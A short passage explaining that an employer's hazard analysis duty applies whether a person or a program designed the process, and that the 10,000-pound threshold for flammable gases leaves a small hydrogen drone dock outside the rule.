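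The employer has this duty whether a person or a program designed the process. But for flammable gases, the hazard analysis rule generally applies only to sites that hold at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). A small hydrogen dock would hold less than that, so this rule would not require the drone company to analyse it.
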